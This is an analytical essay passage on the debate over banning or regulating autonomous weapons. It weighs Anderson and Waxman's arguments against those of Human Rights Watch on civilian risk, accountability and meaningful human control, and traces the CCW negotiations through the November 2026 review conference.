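Human Rights Watch observes that nobody has proved either that technology could solve the problem or that it couldn't, and in the meantime it appeals to the precautionary principle. It takes this from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. It counts the expense of negotiating and carrying out a treaty, but omits the harm that worries Anderson and Waxman most, the loss of civilians whom better weapons might have spared. Once this possible harm from a ban is counted alongside the possible harm from the weapons, the principle no longer favours one side.

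The burden of proof should probably be different for using a weapon and for researching it. A state already has to review a weapon before fielding it, and Anderson and Waxman want to spell out the tests of lawfulness for autonomous weapons. Doubt about whether a weapon can recognise civilians is therefore a reason not to use it among them, but a much weaker reason to stop the research that could resolve the doubt. Human Rights Watch's proposed ban on development would allow some of this research, because it covers only technology that is useful exclusively for fully autonomous weapons or explicitly intended for them. Engineers could let a program record which targets it would have attacked while people made the actual decisions, and then compare the two. But the ban would apparently stop them if they did this to build an autonomous weapon.

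Arkin's hypothesis is also hard to test. Suppose human crews wrongly hit civilians in 1% of attacks and a machine does so in 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, analysts would need records of about 4,700 attacks by each. The attacks would also have to be comparable. Suppose instead that machines err in 0.5% of desert attacks and 5% of city attacks, and crews in 1% and 3%. If an army carries out 90% of its machine attacks in the desert but splits its crews' attacks equally between desert and city, the overall error rate is 0.95% for machines and 2% for crews. The machines would look about twice as safe even though they are more dangerous in cities.

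Settling the question with evidence from the wars of 2025 and 2026 would require knowing how many times weapons attacked targets that no person had chosen, how many of those attacks harmed civilians, and how human crews did in similar conditions. Armies rarely publish any of this. Investigators may be unable to tell from a wreck whether the weapon was choosing its own target, since that can depend on a software setting. Arguments for or against a ban based on civilian safety therefore still lack the data to support them.

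Campaigners now describe autonomous weapons as a present danger. An Amnesty International programme director said in November 2026 that they "are no longer a hypothetical future threat", according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty to Restrict* (2026). That month, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Ten years earlier, at least 25 states had still described the weapons as an emerging technology. But we cannot infer from a weapon's existence how often it errs, or whether a person would have erred less.

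Systems that only advise human targeters, such as the Maven system American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran, need to be considered separately from autonomous weapons. If people approve a strike that such a system suggested and the strike kills civilians, the deaths are evidence about how people use a machine's advice. They would be relevant to autonomous weapons mainly if the operators' approval was a formality.

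### Who answers for the harm

The third argument, which Anderson and Waxman state well, is that autonomous weapons seem to leave nobody responsible. Nobody can punish a computer. The soldier in the field cannot be expected to understand its programming, its designers work under product liability law rather than the law of war crimes, and the planners could not know exactly how it would behave. Anderson and Waxman answer that criminal trials are not the only or main way to enforce the law of armed conflict. They think the law protects people best when it binds a whole side, through its planning and rules of engagement, and when other states penalize a side that breaks it. They say it would be a pity to give up real reductions in harm "simply in order to satisfy an a priori principle" that a human must always be accountable. They add "assuming there are any such gains", so this answer depends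 on the same unproved benefit as their answer about dignity.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which the chapter does not cite, had already conceded part of this by accepting that responsibility would fall "relatively easily" on the state that used the weapon. The gap it describes concerns individuals. A crime requires both an act and a guilty state of mind, so a weapon that kills a surrendering soldier commits no crime, because it has no state of mind. On the report's reading of the law, a commander is directly responsible only if they deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime.

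The doctrine of command responsibility also makes superiors criminally liable if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Human Rights Watch finds that it fits autonomous weapons badly, because the machine has committed no crime in the legal sense and nobody can punish it. Its commander may also have had no warning, or no means of stopping it in time. Civil claims would also be hard to win in the United States, where the armed forces are immune from suits over combat and over acts abroad, and contractors who follow government specifications share much of that protection. A no-fault scheme could compensate victims, but it would not hold anyone to blame.

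Human Rights Watch adds that accountability is more than an a priori principle, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute war crimes. This is true, but the obligation does not require states to find a culprit for every wrongful death. There may also be no criminal when a guided missile malfunctions and hits a house. The important question is how far autonomy widens this gap in accountability. A court can judge a commander's decision to release a weapon into a crowded street knowing that it cannot recognise civilians. The difficult case is a weapon that passed its review, stayed within its limits and then killed a family for reasons that nobody can reconstruct.

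Even there, the gap might narrow with experience. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put commanders on notice about every robot of the same model. It seems that it would if the robots run identical software, because a fault in one copy of a program is probably present in all of them, whereas a soldier's crime reveals little about other soldiers. After the first known failure, a commander who kept using the weapon in the same conditions could hardly plead ignorance. This depends on armies reporting failures, which they may be reluctant to do.

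States could also write a rule that assigns the responsibility. Human Rights Watch suggests that a ban treaty could make violators answerable for whatever the weapon does, and a treaty that permitted some autonomous weapons could likewise make whoever activates them answerable. Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) contains the objection that it is "arguably unjust" to hold people liable for a system beyond their control. That objection is less persuasive when they chose to activate the system knowing they would be unable to control it. Cantrell's master's thesis, *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), also concludes that worries about responsibility justify regulation but not a ban.

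State responsibility is still not a sufficient substitute for criminal trials. Somebody has to impose the sanctions, and the states most likely to field advanced weapons are among the hardest to sanction. In the chapter, Anderson and Waxman give no example of a state that changed its conduct under such pressure. They show that the law would keep some force without criminal trials, but they don't show that the loss to victims would be small.

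### Meaningful human control or neutrality

Many participants in the debate hoped that a single standard, meaningful human control, would deal with all three problems by requiring a substantial human role in each use of force. Human Rights Watch argues that control during design and deployment is not enough, and that people must control the choice of target in every attack. Somebody with a conscience would then make the decision, apply the law to the actual circumstances and answer for the result.

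Anderson and Waxman object first that the phrase "meaningful human control" attracts support because it is ambiguous. The United States can accept it and say that its weapons have the proper amount of control, while campaigners will take it to mean that no truly autonomous weapon could qualify. Other advanced military powers may urge everyone to adopt the standard while secretly building weapons that violate it.

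Anderson and Waxman, though specialists, treat human control and human judgement as one idea in the chapter, and diplomats could do the same. They say that the idea of human control appears in Directive 3000.09, but the Directive's phrase, which they quote correctly in their introduction, is about "human judgment". Judgement is not obviously the same as control. O'Connell quotes an American explanation that the Directive's phrase does not require manual control of the weapon, only "broader human involvement", and considers this less than the law demands of commanders.

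Supporters of the standard partly admit the charge. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, write that the details "have been left open so as to foster conversation and agreement", and that it is time to fill them in. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) proposes defining autonomous weapons as those that operate "without the necessary forms of human control", so the dispute becomes which forms are necessary. Stop Killer Robots later divided the concept into decision-making, technological and operational components. Human Rights Watch points out that negotiators of earlier treaties, including those on landmines and cluster munitions, settled the detailed definitions last.

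The most definite version comes from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, whose conditions O'Connell endorses. The operator must understand the full context of the specific attack, be able to notice unexpected changes, keep the power to suspend or abort, and have time to deliberate on the attack's significance. These conditions have real content, but O'Connell says they amount to a ban on autonomous systems. Read literally, they would also rule out a ship's missile defence at its fastest setting, where nobody has time to deliberate. Anderson and Waxman seem right that agreement on the phrase would end once people had to settle what it means.

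Anderson and Waxman's second, more fundamental objection is that the law's core principles, which they list here as necessity, distinction, proportionality and humanity, all concern effects, while meaningful human control prescribes a method, whether or not that method protects people best. They think the rules should be neutral between human and machine and favor whichever does less harm on the battlefield.

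The list leaves out precautions in attack, which Anderson and Waxman count among the three basic rules of targeting earlier in the chapter. That rule is largely about method, since commanders who take every feasible precaution comply with it even if the result is terrible. Proportionality also concerns the harm an attacker expects, not the harm that follows. So the law already regulates how people decide as well as what happens. States have also banned a weapon without agreeing that it broke the core principles. According to Human Rights Watch, they prohibited blinding lasers in 1995 partly out of shared horror. The precedent is imperfect because permanent blindness is itself an effect of the weapon.

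Another reply to the neutrality proposal is that legal duties apply to people. A machine can behave as the law requires, but it cannot owe anyone a duty or breach one. The passage on precautions that Anderson and Waxman quote refers to the decision of "the person responsible". The law they defend therefore cannot be completely neutral about who decides. It can be neutral about tools, but the commander must still know enough about the weapon and the conditions of its use to do the legal analysis before launch. We can conclude from this that considerable human control is needed, without assuming that humans are better than machines.

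Anderson and Waxman could accept this much, since they criticise meaningful human control only where it adds to existing duties. The remaining disagreement is about a machine that has proved better than people at sparing civilians in some setting and whose commander understands it. Under a neutral rule, an army that owned such a machine might be not only permitted but legally obliged to prefer it, because attackers must take feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. O'Connell would still prohibit using it to kill anyone unless a person was present for the decision.

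## Gradual regulation: the 2017 proposal and the record to November 2026

Anderson and Waxman considered the principles of existing law adequate for autonomous weapons, but expected armies to need much more detailed standards for applying them to software. They wanted those standards to develop from military practice, with a treaty coming last, if at all.

### Practice first, treaty last

Anderson and Waxman would start with the states at or near the technical frontier, such as the United States and its NATO and Asian allies. Officials from these states would tell one another informally how they interpret the law for particular weapons and uses, without claiming to make new law. They would use these exchanges to develop common standards and best practices, detailed enough for engineers to test. After an "extended period of gestation", the states might codify the results, most likely in a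 new CCW protocol. Anderson and Waxman admit that this process is slow, and they call it "unapologetically state-centric" because it gives international institutions and advocacy groups only a small role.

Anderson and Waxman offer no sample standard, but one might require a weapon to break off its attack within two seconds of an abort signal in 99 of 100 trials, some of them under heavy radio interference. Engineers could measure that, and two armies could compare results. To measure whether a weapon allows "appropriate" human judgement, they would first have to define "appropriate" through requirements of this kind.

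Anderson and Waxman give two reasons for waiting to negotiate a treaty. The first is that formal negotiations bring their own diplomatic pressures, and governments that start them too early tend to lock themselves into rigid positions. In informal talks, officials can try out a legal view and later change it. The second is that a treaty written before the weapons exist can only contain generalities, which the law of armed conflict already supplies.

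The plan comes from a 2014 article they wrote with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department. It proposed an international instrument, national rules, and guidance for weapon makers and armed forces. At a minimum, the instrument would confirm that existing law governs autonomous weapons, that they are not inherently illegal, and that states must review them. It could also specify what commanders must know before launch, require a human override or a self-neutralising mechanism, or set a minimum standard for sensors. The instrument need not be a treaty, and they leaned towards something like the *Tallinn Manual*, but with states more directly involved. In that manual, experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre set out how existing law applies to cyber warfare.

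In 2014 they wanted all three levels to advance in parallel. They saw a "probably short-lived" opportunity to write rules before armies fielded the weapons in large numbers. The 2017 chapter puts much more weight on national practice coming first. The two ideas partly conflict, because if the rules must reflect experience with real systems, many of those systems will be in service before the rules are ready. Heyns had warned that vested interests would form at that stage.

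Anderson and Waxman acknowledge that their proposal depends on the leading states coming to see a strategic interest in more transparency than they would otherwise prefer, because shared norms need shared information. This condition is hard to meet, since the most useful thing an army could tell others is when its sensors fail, which is also what an enemy would most like to know.

### The comparison with cyber-weapons

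If new weapons need early treaties, it is odd that nobody campaigns as hard for a treaty on cyber-weapons. Anderson (2016), in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, pointed out that states had already used cyber-weapons and that these were spreading quickly, while fully autonomous weapons were mostly hypothetical. Some cyber-weapons can copy themselves and spread beyond anyone's control. They can damage power grids, water systems and banks in many places at once, whereas a robot can harm only what is within its reach. Small teams, or even individuals, can write them. Yet he saw no "Ban Killer Apps" campaign, and governments seemed content with expert manuals, policy statements and best practices.

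Anderson's explanation, which he labels speculative, rests on states' interests. Many states can make cyber-weapons, so they think realistically about what they would give up under a treaty. Only a handful could build advanced autonomous weapons, which gives many others a reason to restrain those few. Some may want time to catch up, while others may want to hold back the United States or trade their support for benefits elsewhere.

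The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules in 2026, which fits this account. But a state without such weapons may also support a treaty because it expects them to be used against it, and Anderson's evidence cannot distinguish that motive from envy or bargaining. Campaigners can also use his comparison to argue that if states resist regulating cyber-weapons because so many already have them, a weapon should be regulated before many states have it.

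He also expected autonomous weapons to remain difficult to make, noting that advanced military drones need a sophisticated industrial base and would rarely, if ever, reach non-state groups. Ten years later Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that individuals and criminal groups could easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons. Both may be right, since a large armed drone is a very different machine from a small one with target-recognition software. But the small, cheap kind is a problem for gradual regulation, because a few advanced states cannot set standards for everyone who can build it.

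### From the expert group to the American declaration

The CCW talks moved to a formal process much earlier than Anderson and Waxman advised. After three informal expert meetings, states decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all parties, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states must check whether new weapons are lawful.

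This is close to the minimum instrument of the 2014 article, though states did not add that autonomous weapons are not inherently illegal. The early formal talks therefore produced something Anderson and his colleagues wanted. The principles are also as general as the group had predicted, so an engineer could not test a weapon against them.

The US Defense Department meanwhile reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, keeping its standard of "appropriate" human judgement and its senior approvals. The new version added the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to help officials with the approvals. It also extended the exemption for supervised defensive systems to those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This roughly matches the 2014 article's recommendation that states adopt public national policies and revise them as the technology changes.

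A month later in The Hague, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, the closest match so far to what Anderson and Waxman advised. The declaration is not legally binding. States that endorse it promise to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, test systems throughout their service life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

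The declaration is informal, nonbinding and led by the United States, yet it is hardly more concrete than the UN principles. Endorsers promise rigorous testing but have not agreed on an error rate, a number of trials or a method of measurement. The declaration's first version also committed states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage from the version that other states endorsed in November 2023. Avoiding a treaty negotiation evidently does not by itself produce specific rules or prevent states from removing difficult ones.

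The declaration and the Directive only partly meet the condition of transparency, because they show outsiders which procedures the United States follows but not how well its weapons perform. The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command could increase or reduce transparency, and for Anderson and Waxman's purposes, its disclosures will matter more than the number of weapons it fields. A single command would bring together the test results and combat records that shared standards require and could exchange them with allies, but it would also have strong operational reasons to keep them secret.

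### The votes and the draft elements

Most governments wanted to go further than the declaration. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 164 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, 161 did so in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025. The resolutions are not binding, and the votes overstate support for a treaty. The 2023 resolution mainly stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General for a report. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, a bare majority.

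That text comes from a 2023 compromise, in which states told the expert group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group could therefore draft the contents without deciding whether they would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and revised it repeatedly over 30 days of formal meetings.

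Much of the December version of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) restates existing law. For example, states may use autonomous weapons only in accordance with distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Other passages are more specific and would bar states from making, acquiring or transferring any autonomous weapon that they cannot use lawfully, except for the small numbers needed for training and developing countermeasures, which they would later have to destroy.

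The draft also required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that in January 2026 the chair's team moved this requirement from the duties under existing law to those specific to autonomous weapons. The change matters because existing law binds states whatever happens to the draft, but a duty specific to these weapons may look like new law that they are free to refuse.

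States were still arguing over the phrase in the final week. In the new wording, "control and human judgment", "human" describes only the judgement. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted it to describe both. It also urged states to keep draft measures ensuring that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission, and that somebody can deactivate it. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

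The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, a day after the last revised draft listed on the session page of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The following week, In den Bosch summarised the result, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting. He said states had agreed on a description of the weapons, on how existing law applies, and on measures to reduce risk and assign responsibility. They had also agreed to require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and had partly specified how people exercise them. He called it "a monumental result". Austria's delegate said it remained well below expectations, because a few delegations had pushed through fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had disappeared.

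The agreement on a description of the weapons counts against Anderson and Waxman's 2013 prediction that states would never agree on which weapons a ban covered. The ICRC (2026) called the July draft's description "workable and principled", though the chair was still suggesting changes to it on the first day of the last session. But describing a subject for discussion is easier than defining a prohibited weapon, because a description doesn't require any state to give anything up. The dispute over human control supports Anderson and Waxman's warning that states would endorse such a phrase while disagreeing about its meaning.

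One part of the Geneva process resembles Anderson and Waxman's idea. In March the UN Institute for Disarmament Research introduced a field manual that lists the legal questions raised by realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. At the August session it ran workshops on such scenarios for delegates. This work is closer to the *Tallinn Manual* than to a treaty, and it shows that concrete work can go on alongside formal talks.

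### The review conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. Peru's ambassador chaired the committee on the subject. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted binding rules, and the Red Cross wanted states to draft them within a year. Russia had said in September that existing law was sufficient, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion.

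On the first day, Russia held up the meeting by objecting to its agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, NPR reported. At 4:30 on Saturday morning, delegates compromised and agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether the accord would be legally binding. Talks will continue in 2027, but neither the seven states nor the United States got the mandate they had asked for.

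Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that it might fall short. Some negotiators said it showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a treaty. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations, while activists quoted by ABC News also blamed the United States.

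Both readings are defensible, depending on the baseline. Since 2023 states had been allowed only to formulate elements, and they may now work on an accord with a set date, which is a small step forward. But the conference failed to meet the goal of binding rules in 2026, and it postponed the main disagreement without narrowing it.

The states had just agreed by consensus that existing law applies, but NPR concluded that the weapons "will remain unregulated" for at least two years. Anderson and Waxman had complained of this same misunderstanding.

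### Whether events bear out the chapter

Anderson and Waxman's only forecast about the talks was that pushing a treaty "too quickly out of the box" would very likely fail. They declined to predict whether a CCW protocol would emerge, so they did not predict the absence of one in 2026. At the end of the chapter, they said it was unclear how, or even whether, the debate over a treaty would proceed.

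It is also unclear whether the forecast has been tested. States have not opened treaty negotiations, so none have failed. Anderson and Waxman never say how much time would be enough. States first held expert meetings on these weapons in 2014, and activists now say drones able to strike by themselves have appeared in a few conflicts, though not widely. If a treaty is still premature, the forecast needs some account of when it would no longer be, because otherwise any failure will seem to confirm the forecast.

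The consensus rule alone could explain most of what happened. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a negotiating mandate, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. Real objections are not independent, but the calculation shows how easily a body that requires consensus can fail to adopt a mandate even when nearly every party supports it.

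For the same reason, the failure is only weak evidence for Anderson and Waxman's explanation. As an invented example, a mandate might have a 95% chance of failing if they are right about premature talks and an 85% chance if they are wrong. Someone who gave their explanation a 50% chance before the failure should then raise that to only about 53%. A high chance of failure in either case seems realistic, because Russia openly opposed new restrictions and the United States wanted only optional guidelines.

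Evidence about how positions changed is more useful. In den Bosch said that detailed work on the text had moved delegations away from political positioning, the opposite of what Anderson and Waxman expected, but as chair he had reason to praise the process. Russia said that its position was unchanged. The United States hardened its position between its 2024 and 2025 votes, but a new administration had taken office in between, which is a more likely cause than pressure from negotiations that had not begun.

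The record supports Anderson and Waxman's other reason, that early texts stay abstract, a little better. The elements are mostly general, but states finished them in 2026, when there were real weapons to discuss, so a lack of designs can't be the whole explanation. Every state had to accept each sentence, and vague sentences are easier to accept. No state had a veto over the American declaration, but it is general too, perhaps because its sponsors wanted many states to endorse it.

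A majority vote would have overcome Russia's veto, but Russia and the United States would still have opposed a treaty. Its supporters could still negotiate one without them, as states did outside the CCW for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Anderson and Waxman would reply that the rules would then bind the states least likely to build the weapons. Their own alternative also depends on Russia and the United States, and it has not been fully tried either. The United States and its allies have exchanged general principles for years, but they have not published common engineering standards or shared enough information for outsiders to judge whether they are converging on any.
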